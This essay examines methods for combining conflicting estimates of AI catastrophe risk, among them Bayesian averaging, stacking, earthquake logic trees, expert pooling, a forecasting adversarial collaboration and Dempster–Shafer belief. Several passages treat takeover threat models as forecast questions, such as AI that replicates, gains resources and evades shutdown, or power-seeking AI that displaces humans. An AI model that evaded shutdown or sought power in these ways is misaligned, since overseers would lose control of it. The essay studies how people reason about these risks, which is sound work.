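The rule assumes that one of the candidates is the true model. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) calls this a critical assumption and notes that the standard software typically gives every candidate the same prior probability. The assumption is false for AI risk, since even Carlsmith accepts that his premises omit some routes to catastrophe.

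When no candidate model is true, more data can make the average worse. Yao and colleagues explain that with enough data, all the weight goes to the single model closest to the truth, even when a combination would be closer. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) illustrates this with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to the class if it lies inside at least two circles, and each candidate model predicts that the class is the inside of one circle. A majority vote among the models classifies every point correctly, but Bayesian model averaging shifts its weight onto one model as data accumulate, and its accuracy falls. This happens even if the models' error rates are nearly the same, such as 20% and 19.99%.

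The same thing could happen with rival models of AI. Suppose there are 40 separate forecasts about whether particular industries will adopt AI quickly. The concerned model gives each a 70% chance of coming true, the skeptical model gives each 20%, and half come true. A mixture with 60% of the weight on the concerned model would have given each forecast a 50% chance, which matches the share that came true. The table shows what Bayesian model averaging does instead, starting from equal weights.

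| Forecasts resolved, half of them true | Weight on the concerned model | Averaged probability for the next forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% |
| 20 | 94% | 67% |
| 40 | 99.6% | 70% |

The average started 5 percentage points from the true rate and ended 20 points from it. If the modeler used the same weights for catastrophe, the estimated risk would rise from 10% to 19.9%. The concerned model would seem almost completely confirmed, although the evidence showed only that this model had been less wrong about adoption.

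Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights that make the mixture predict best. The modeler leaves out one observation at a time, fits each model to the rest, and scores the mixture's predictions for the missing observations. In the adoption example, stacking would choose the 60% weight. When feasible, though, Yao and colleagues prefer to build one larger model that contains the rivals as special cases. For AI risk, that larger model would be a merged graph, with the problems that merging brings.

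Stacking also needs outcomes to score the models against, and there are no past AI catastrophes. A modeler could stack the two camps' models on short-term forecasts, but the weights would measure which camp's models best predict the next few years. Even on short-term questions, a single weight can hide important differences in accuracy. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, for example, was good on technology but poor on its social effects.

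Another weakness of Bayesian model averaging is that it penalizes vague models. Suppose two people have the same account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, but one thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years and the other thinks it is equally likely in any of the next 100. The first person's model gives year 10 a 5% chance, and the second's gives it 1%. If AGI arrives that year, the first model's weight relative to the second's rises fivefold, even though the second person thought year 10 was as likely as any other. Yao and colleagues describe a similar case in which widening a model's prior barely affects its estimates but divides its weight by 10 or 100.

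Some statisticians defend averaging even when every candidate model is wrong. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) quotes Edward George's argument that a mixture can predict better than any single model on the list, because combinations can approximate models outside it. The review also reports the main objection, that it seems illogical to assign probabilities to a set of models while knowing that the true one isn't among them. It cites a response from Clyde and Iversen that treats the models as options for a decision-maker to choose between. The weight w then doesn't have to be the probability that the concerned camp is right. But the decision-maker still needs a way to tell good choices from bad ones, and there are no scores to use for catastrophe.

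A simpler remedy is to reserve some weight for the possibility that both models are wrong. If each camp's model gets 45% of the weight and "neither" gets 10%, the two models contribute 9.1 percentage points to the total risk. A catastrophe risk of 5% under "neither" would bring the total to 9.6%, and a risk of 50% would bring it to 14.1%. Nobody has a model for the risk under "neither", so the modeler should report the figure they used and how much the result depends on it.

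### Earthquake engineers' weights

Engineers who design dams and power stations rely on mixtures of earthquake models, which they build with a logic tree whose branches are alternative models and settings. *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Zanetti, 2023) gives a simple example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two models. One might apply a standard formula for how often earthquakes of each size occur, and the other might use known faults. A panel of experts usually provides the weights, and engineers almost always summarize the result with the weighted mean.

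Seismologists disagree about what those weights mean. According to Marzocchi and colleagues, no practitioner believes that any branch is the true model. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that the branches can in practice cover every possibility without overlapping. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, accepts that models are never true and interprets a weight as the probability that a model is the best of those considered. This interpretation makes sense of the weights, since only one model can be the best, but it explains the mean less well, because the best of several poor models may still give a figure far from the truth.

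Marzocchi and colleagues explain their own doubts about the mean with biased coins. Tim has two coins, with a 30% and a 40% chance of heads. Tom has three, with chances of 70%, 70% and 80%. If someone picks Tim or Tom at random before every toss, and then one of his coins at random, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But if they toss the same unknown coin every time, the long-run rate will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, never 54%. Earthquake hazard is like the second case, since a site has one true rate of strong shaking. Marzocchi and colleagues therefore want engineers to see the whole spread of results, in which the mean has no special status.

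For a bet on a single toss, however, 54% is the right probability in both cases. The cases differ only when there are several tosses. The chance of two heads in a row is 29% if the coin changes between tosses and 33% if it stays the same, because a first head is then evidence that the coin is one of Tom's. A permanent AI catastrophe can happen only once, so the mean is enough for a decision that nobody can revise. The spread matters if the decision-maker can wait and learn which model is better.

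### What the 10% means

Neither camp believes that the risk is 10%. The concerned group's median is twice that, and the skeptics' is about one-eightieth of it. Keith raised the general problem in climate research in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), after he and M. Granger Morgan had collected climate experts' judgments. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a 2014 talk, Morgan advises against combining experts' judgments in most cases and prefers to show the range of their views. He says that if the experts use very different models of the science, the combined result may not adequately represent what any of them thinks.

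Morgan objects most firmly to combining experts' judgments when the result will go into a further nonlinear calculation, where equal changes in the input don't produce equal changes in the output. Suppose one expert thinks the yearly risk of some disaster is zero and another thinks it is 2%. These average 1% a year, which implies a 63% risk over a century. But the experts' individual risks over a century are 0% and 87%, which average 43%. This is a good argument for mixing only the final outcomes, as P = wA + (1 − w)B does, and against feeding the result into another model.

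He also warns that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it, especially where the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. Much of the AI dispute is about such behavior. He doesn't think a panel of experts should be a representative sample, because its purpose is to cover the main perspectives in a field. The number of panelists on each side is therefore no guide to w. For example, the equal size of Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups doesn't make their views equally probable.

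The best reply is that 10% can be the belief of a funder or an official who has listened to both camps and can't tell which is right, even if neither camp believes it. A patient whose two doctors disagree about a diagnosis is in the same position. Her uncertainty reflects both opinions, and it isn't a mistake just because neither doctor shares it.

Morgan's own talk supports this kind of mixture. He describes work by John Evans and colleagues on the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde, where health experts judged how likely each of several rival biological models was to be correct. Each expert could then hold a mixture of models as a personal judgment. Morgan's 2014 paper in *PNAS*, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, also treats uncertainty about a model's form as a separate issue from combining experts' judgments. Someone who publishes a 10% estimate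 for AI should therefore say whose weight it uses. It would be false to write "experts put the risk at 10%", but other people can examine the claim "I give each camp a 50% chance of being right".

A group can also endorse a mixture without its members believing it. Zanetti describes the rules that a US committee on earthquake hazards set out in 1997. The rules let experts on a panel accept different models and probabilities, as long as they agree that the combined distribution represents the panel as a group or the wider scientific community. The two AI camps could make a similar agreement without either changing its mind, though the skeptics would have to accept a figure that comes almost entirely from the other side's model.

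Defenders of averaging also point to its record on questions where forecasts can be scored. Arithmetic guarantees part of that success. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The squared error of the averaged forecast is never greater than the average squared error of the individual forecasts.

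| | Concerned model, 20% | Skeptical model, 0.12% | Average of the two scores | Score of the mixture, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Catastrophe | 0.640 | 0.998 | 0.819 | 0.809 |

The mixture does better than picking one of the models at random, whatever happens. But in each row, one of the two models does better than the mixture, and the guarantee would hold even for two numbers chosen at random. Averaging is most useful when people's errors are partly independent and so tend to cancel out. Members of the same camp have read many of the same arguments, so their errors may cancel much less than you would expect from the number of forecasters.

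The precision of w is harder to defend. Zanetti quotes Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, who ask why someone who has trouble forming precise probabilities for events would find it easier to form precise weights for models. Earthquake experts often describe a model's likelihood only in words, and analysts' choices in turning those words into numbers can raise or lower the estimated hazard. Zanetti would prefer a range of probabilities with a statement of how confident the experts are in it. For the two AI camps, a weight from 25% to 75% gives a risk from 5% to 15%. This range reflects the uncertainty about the weight better than 10.06% does, although it doesn't include either camp's own figure.

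The other main objection is that a mixture describes no mechanism, so it gives a policymaker nothing to act on. But the models behind the 10% figure still describe mechanisms, and she can use those. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) shows how to choose an intervention using several causal models. The policymaker first merges the compatible models, which must, among other things, agree on how any variables they share affect each other. If two models conflict only in parts that the intervention doesn't affect, she can set those parts aside and merge the rest. Where conflicts remain, she assigns probabilities to the different ways of combining the models, based on how reliable she thinks the experts are. She can then calculate the probability that an intervention will work and compare it with the cost.

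A similar calculation for the two AI camps would start with each model's estimate of a policy's effect. Suppose a program of alignment research would cut the risk from 20% to 15% in the concerned model and leave the skeptical model's 0.12% unchanged. Suppose also that stronger safeguards in hospitals, banks and power grids would cut the two risks to 18% and 0.06%. With equal weights, the research lowers the mixture's risk by 2.5 percentage points and the safeguards lower it by about 1.0.

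The skeptical model barely affects this comparison, because a policy that removed all of that model's risk and none of the concerned model's would lower the mixture by only 0.06 points. Skeptics who accept the method can still affect the decision through their estimates of each policy's drawbacks, including its expense and any harm it might do. If the drawbacks are equal, the research reduces the risk more for any w above about 2%, so the policymaker can rank these two policies without choosing between weights of 25%, 50% and 75%.

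## Finding what the disagreement turns on

Evidence can change how much weight each of two camps deserves only if the camps predict it differently. People trying to settle the AI dispute therefore look for cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change someone's estimate of the risk. The most thorough search so far brought 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants together for eight weeks.

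### An adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about the risk from AI, and neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments for concern, while others thought the experts spent too much time with people who shared their views.

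In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tested these explanations through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents practice stating each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Of the 11 skeptics, nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

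The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's positions and then proposed cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising of the roughly 250 resulting ideas into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. Nearly all the questions were about events by 2030.

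For each question, participants gave the chance that the answer would be yes, and their probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 if it was. The researchers worked out the probability for a no from this rule:

risk now = P(yes) × risk if yes + P(no) × risk if no

### Scoring a crux by expected change in belief

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scoring with an invented forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. The rule then implies that she will lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. The expected size of her change is 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or about 5.6 percentage points.

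A more dramatic event can score lower. If another event would raise Alice's estimate from 20% to 60%, but she gives it only a 1% chance, her expected change is about 0.8 percentage points. She will almost certainly learn that the event didn't happen, and because she already expected that, her estimate will barely move.

Alice's possible rises and falls balance exactly, at 2.8 points each. As with the mixture of models, a consistent forecaster can't expect evidence to raise or lower her estimate on average. One skeptic in the study noticed this and immediately multiplied their forecast by ten, because they saw about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upward. By the same rule, a skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that a crux will move them above 1%.

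The study's main measure of a crux uses logarithms, because the researchers think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The crux score is the expected improvement in that log score from learning the answer to a question, as a percentage of the improvement from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. Alice's question scores about 2.1%, roughly as high as some of the concerned group's best questions, so even a good crux would leave her very unsure about the catastrophe itself.

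### The strongest questions

The table gives group medians for six of the questions. Each entry is a separate median, so the numbers in each row don't have to satisfy the averaging rule.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Skeptics: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
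| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters give over 90% to a technology able to cause human extinction existing by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
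| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would learn most from a change in the alignment researchers' views, and the skeptics from a change in the superforecasters' views. The median skeptic would not move at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. Participants weren't necessarily planning to copy their peers, since a change of mind by people whose reasoning they trust would probably mean that something convincing had happened. But these questions are unhelpful to an outsider because they show whom each group trusts without identifying which fact about AI would persuade them.

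The question about replication and shutdown was the best one for bringing the groups together. The question is whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project will find that leading models have all three abilities in the table. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would reduce the expected disagreement more than learning the answer to any other question. The researchers work through one pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

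| | Chance of yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, a skeptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

The researchers combine the two chances of a yes using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22%. Weighting the last two gaps by this probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, so the answer would shrink the disagreement by about one point. On the study's logarithmic measure the reduction is 5.35%, which is the basis of its headline finding that one of the best cruxes would close about 5% of the gap.

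A yes would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They are expected to converge only because a no is more likely and would reassure Yael. That expectation depends on Blake's doubts about the event, which bring the combined probability of a yes down to 22%. At Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael's possible rise and fall cancel out.

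With an ideal crux, people disagree about whether an event will happen but agree on how likely catastrophe would be if it did. In the researchers' invented example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Once they know whether it has happened, they will nearly agree. The real groups found no crux that would bring their estimates so close together. If evaluators did find the three dangerous abilities, the median skeptic would put the risk at 1% and the median concerned participant would still put it at 25%.

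Explosive growth was a poor crux for the real groups, partly because participants disagreed about whether it would make catastrophe more or less likely. The researchers asked for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The concerned group's median answer was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less, and four said it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others reasoned that people must have learned to control AI to get so much work out of it. The concerned group was itself divided between these interpretations. In a merged graph, participants who interpreted growth differently would need different conditional probabilities on the same arrow.

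The scores are also imprecise. One question asked about two AI disasters within three years, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median risk given such disasters was 37%. When the researchers asked for about an hour's work on the same question, the median was 17%, so the disasters went from raising the group's estimate of the risk to lowering it. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. With only 11 people in a group, many of the rankings could have come out differently with other participants. The researchers also asked about one event at a time, so nobody knows how far several surprises together would move either group. The 5% figure is therefore rough, but no plausible correction would make the answer to any of these questions settle the dispute.

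### How little either side moved

During the project, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and no one in that group raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and governments had begun to react. Yet concerned participants had often said that particular policies would hardly change their estimates, so people may be bad at predicting what will change their estimates.

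This kind of stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had taken part in such projects in their own fields, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave complicated answers. Some of those scholars had new studies of their own to learn from, while the AI forecasters had mostly each other's arguments.

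Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. In a final survey, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments largely matched the opponents' own. The skeptics could explain why alignment might be hard and why systems with different goals might all seek power. They knew the concerned camp's variables but gave them low probabilities or little importance. Skeptics who haven't spent 80 hours on the subject, as these had, may not know those variables.

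The concerned group's list included the argument that survival requires many things to go right, as Soares had argued against Carlsmith. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics' account of the concerned position left this argument out. The argument is about how to structure the model, so it can't be expressed by entering a probability in a chain of steps toward extinction.

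The groups' longer-range forecasts show that much of their dispute is about the step from capability to power, which Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. As reasons, the skeptics mentioned cost, political decisions, slow progress in robotics and the many less common tasks that still need people.

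Another large part of the disagreement is about what goals AI would have. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that powerful AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the skeptics gave about 0.02%. The skeptics agreed that an AI could have goals that led it to kill everyone, but saw no strong reason to expect those goals over many harmless ones. The groups were close on some other dangers. The median chance that people would use AI to make life miserable for most of humanity, for instance through a global surveillance state, was 4% among skeptics and 2% in the concerned group.

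### Long theoretical arguments

Participants also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Several skeptics distrusted any forecast that rests on a long series of theoretical steps. Blake said that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory has a firm mathematical basis. Gus, another skeptic, had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be highly skeptical of them. Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the concerned group was about how many things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen.

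Teshi, a concerned participant, replied, much as Soares had, that skeptics treat survival as the default and multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, while the concerned group treats extinction as the default and does the same for survival. A general distrust of long chains of steps can't settle the disagreement, because either outcome can be described as the end of one.

History doesn't determine the default either. Skeptics started from the observations that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has lasted a very long time. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. The participants had no agreed way to choose between these two reference classes.

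Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about whether the concerned group's reliance on theory was a fault. One suggested that the group's position required it, because skeptics can point to the historical record, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it would happen. Another agreed but thought this was a problem for the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader added that an argument's failure to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it.

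The second reader has a point, but the superforecasters' records are less relevant than they look. Most research on such forecasting covers political questions no more than two years ahead, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades. The study also didn't test whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold.

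### What podcast guests disagree about

An adversarial collaboration needs the adversaries' time. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead looked for the sources of disagreement in recorded interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. A group of language models extracted 1,943 conclusions from the interviews, along with the premises behind each.

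The models sorted premises into definitions, claims about current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgments. They also added premises that a speaker seemed to assume but didn't state, which about three quarters of the conclusions needed. Then they compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one, even if the speakers had never met. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible.

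For each of these pairs, the models looked for incompatible claims about the same proposition, then separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree in their forecasts of whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Another of their root disagreements is causal, about whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one.

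| Type of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts account for about two thirds of the root disagreements, far more than their share of what the speakers said. Current facts account for much less than their share, and definitions make up the rest. The same models found a different pattern in arguments about AI companionship, so the method alone doesn't explain this one. In those arguments, forecasts were no more common among disagreements than among premises, and value judgments made up about a third of the disagreements.

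The finding supports treating the AI dispute as a conflict between causal models, but the method detects a disagreement only when both speakers make claims about the same proposition. If one speaker's argument depends on slow adoption by hospitals and another's never mentions adoption, the method records no disagreement. It therefore probably undercounts cases where one speaker's model lacks a variable that another's includes. Koçak and colleagues also grouped the speakers' causal stories, and the most common ones on each side address different questions. Pessimists most often described a misaligned superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans. Optimists most often said there was no credible path to superintelligence soon.

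The five types also don't include claims about which kinds of evidence deserve trust. Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support for their view that causal beliefs and forecasts drive the dispute. The collaboration does support their view that moral values play a small role, but it also found a conflict over theoretical arguments, which has no category of its own among the five types.

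### A search that found no near-term dispute

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted a two-day workshop. Kapoor attended, along with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted the joint statement that the two sides published in Asterisk that November.

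The statement's signers agree that until strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology, spreading gradually as industries learn to rely on it. They think AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expect that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, that people will still do most jobs early that year, and that AI will not be able to discover new science independently.

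The "AI 2027" side agrees "only barely" about early 2029. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. When "AI 2027" came out that April, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031. All three moved later within months because of events and improvements to their timelines model. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

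Suppose the "AI 2027" side gives a 60% chance that strong AGI will not have arrived by 2029, and Narayanan and Kapoor give 99%. If it hasn't arrived by then, someone who now gives each side equal weight would raise the weight on Narayanan and Kapoor only to 62%. If it has, they would raise the weight on "AI 2027" to about 98%. Waiting until 2029 would therefore provide only weak evidence if the outcome both sides expect occurs, and strong evidence only if AGI has already arrived, when it would be too late to prepare.

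The models agree because of how they both treat research. Suppose AI takes over a share of the steps in AI research and does them instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research can then speed up by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − share automated).

| Share of research automated | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

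For most of the path to fully automated AI research, the remaining human work limits overall progress, as the signers agree it will before strong AGI. The "AI 2027" side expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates the research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, to constrain it at that point. The two models therefore differ most about a stage that nobody has yet observed.

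Higher benchmark scores do little to settle the disagreement, because the two sides interpret them differently. "AI 2027" treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks measure real work poorly, so they can predict the same high scores but expect little to follow from them.

### A shared forecast that failed

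The forecast about new science failed within a year. "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a faster method for deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true together, a central problem in computer science. Researchers had widely assumed that any method must take exponential time. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, more than two years before the date in the joint statement.

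A defender of the forecast could reply that Anthropic's staff built the model and set it to work. That would make the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong, since people will have built any AI that exists in 2029. A stronger reply is that a proof isn't science. A computer can check a proof, whereas researchers have to test a new drug on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor's external limits matter least in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The forecast may still hold for laboratory science, but the signers didn't confine it to that.

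The rival models' shared failure is hard to learn from, because an event with the same low probability under both doesn't favor either. Suppose a modeler gives each camp 45% of the weight and keeps 10% for "neither". If both camps gave such a discovery a 10% chance and "neither" gave it 60%, the discovery would raise "neither" to 40% and lower each camp to 30%. If the "AI 2027" side gave it a higher chance than Narayanan and Kapoor did, as "only barely" may suggest, that side's weight would rise relative to theirs. But the normal-technology argument allows methods to improve very fast, so the discovery wouldn't refute its central claim about slow adoption.

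The adversarial collaboration included a similar test. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether AI would solve one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030, and AI's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 should settle the answer as yes. The skeptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. The skeptics' median risk was 0.12% if AI solved one of the problems and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's was 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't, so some of them would have found a yes reassuring. On the participants' own figures, a result both groups thought unlikely leaves the gap between them almost unchanged.

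### Better indicators

The signers of the joint statement wrote that they were working together on metrics to show which of the two futures is approaching. As a test, a reader of Asterisk asked whether it would count as normal technology if AI automates 60% to 70% of AI research tasks by 2027 but people still supply the conceptual breakthroughs. By the formula above, research would be at most 2.5 to 3.3 times faster. Both models allow for that, so the test wouldn't distinguish between them. It would be better to ask each side how much faster research will go once AI does 95% of it. The formula allows up to 20 times, but Narayanan and Kapoor have reasons to expect much less.

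The wording of an indicator matters as much as its subject. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its later panel of AI experts, described in *Introducing LEAP*, to predict what share of their fellow panelists would choose each of several scenarios as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. On average, they expected 23% to choose the "rapid" scenario. The institute's report first presented this figure as an ordinary probability, then corrected the wording after a reader objected. If every expert were certain that exactly 23 panelists in 100 would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, even though nobody thought that scenario had any chance of winning the vote.

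## Reporting and acting without one agreed number

Officials have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows which model is right. A table that keeps the models apart is more useful to them than a single average. It should list each estimate with the outcome it refers to, the deadline and the main reason behind it, and include people who gave no number.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome and deadline | Main reason |
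|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group (Rosenberg and colleagues) | 20% | Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | Powerful AI could easily have harmful goals, and capability soon brings power |
| Skeptics (Rosenberg and colleagues) | 0.12% | The same | Such goals are unlikely, and AI would displace people slowly |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | AI systems may seek power in unintended ways, and people may fail to stop them |
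| Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises | 1% | The same | People would probably contain the damage |
| Kulveit and colleagues | None given | Permanent human disempowerment, no deadline | Economies and states may stop needing people |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Declined | None | Limits outside AI systems slow their effects, and probabilities of this kind have no sound basis |

For extinction or lasting collapse by 2100, the group medians range from 0.12% to 20%. Some individuals' estimates lie outside that range, and the truth may too. The two estimates for 2070 don't belong in the range because they are for a different outcome and an earlier date.

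Even a well-labeled probability is little help in deciding what to do. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular action would change that chance. They want forecasters to say how their estimates would differ under different policies. The table would then need a column for each policy under discussion.

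### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET brief, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the evidence against it, using a method from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical alternative to ordinary probability.

He explains it with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. An expert's view of an AI catastrophe can take the same form, as a triplet [C, N, I] that adds up to 1. C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance.

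Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

For the star, Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6. Low Belief in a claim doesn't mean high confidence that it is false. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a colonel of murder, you have 80% Belief in his guilt but no evidence of his innocence, because the other 20% is the chance that the witness is unreliable, and an unreliable accusation isn't evidence either way.

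Lohn converts a triplet to a probability with the formula C / (C + N), which gives 1/3 for the star. He then applies it to the two camps in Rosenberg and colleagues' study and shows that they could have had the same Belief, even though their initial medians were 25% and 0.1%.

| | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |
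| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 99.85% | 25% |

With these triplets, the groups would agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe but disagree about the strength of the case against it and about how much they don't know. But nobody asked the participants for triplets, so this is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn infers from their arguments that the concerned group would have a high C and the skeptics a high N.

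The 250-fold gap also depends on his conversion formula, which assumes that the unknown evidence would split in the same proportions as the known evidence. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would instead turn the same triplets into probabilities of about 25% for the skeptics and 50% for the concerned group. When ignorance makes up nearly the whole triplet, the probability depends mostly on the rule for handling it.

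### Combining conflicting experts

Suppose expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain, and neither assigns any weight to ignorance. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Lohn multiplies each number in A's triplet by each number in B's.

| | B: catastrophe, 20% | B: no catastrophe, 80% |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe, 15% | 3% (agreement) | 12% (conflict) |
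| A: no catastrophe, 85% | 17% (conflict) | 68% (agreement) |

The conflict totals 29%. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, so Belief in catastrophe is 3 / (3 + 68), or 4.2%. No ignorance is left, so Plausibility is also 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%.

Dempster's result is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats the two views as independent evidence against catastrophe. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling if A and B have read the same papers. When neither expert assigns any belief to ignorance, this method takes the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 17%. Logarithmic pooling is more suitable for AI experts because they have mostly read the same arguments.

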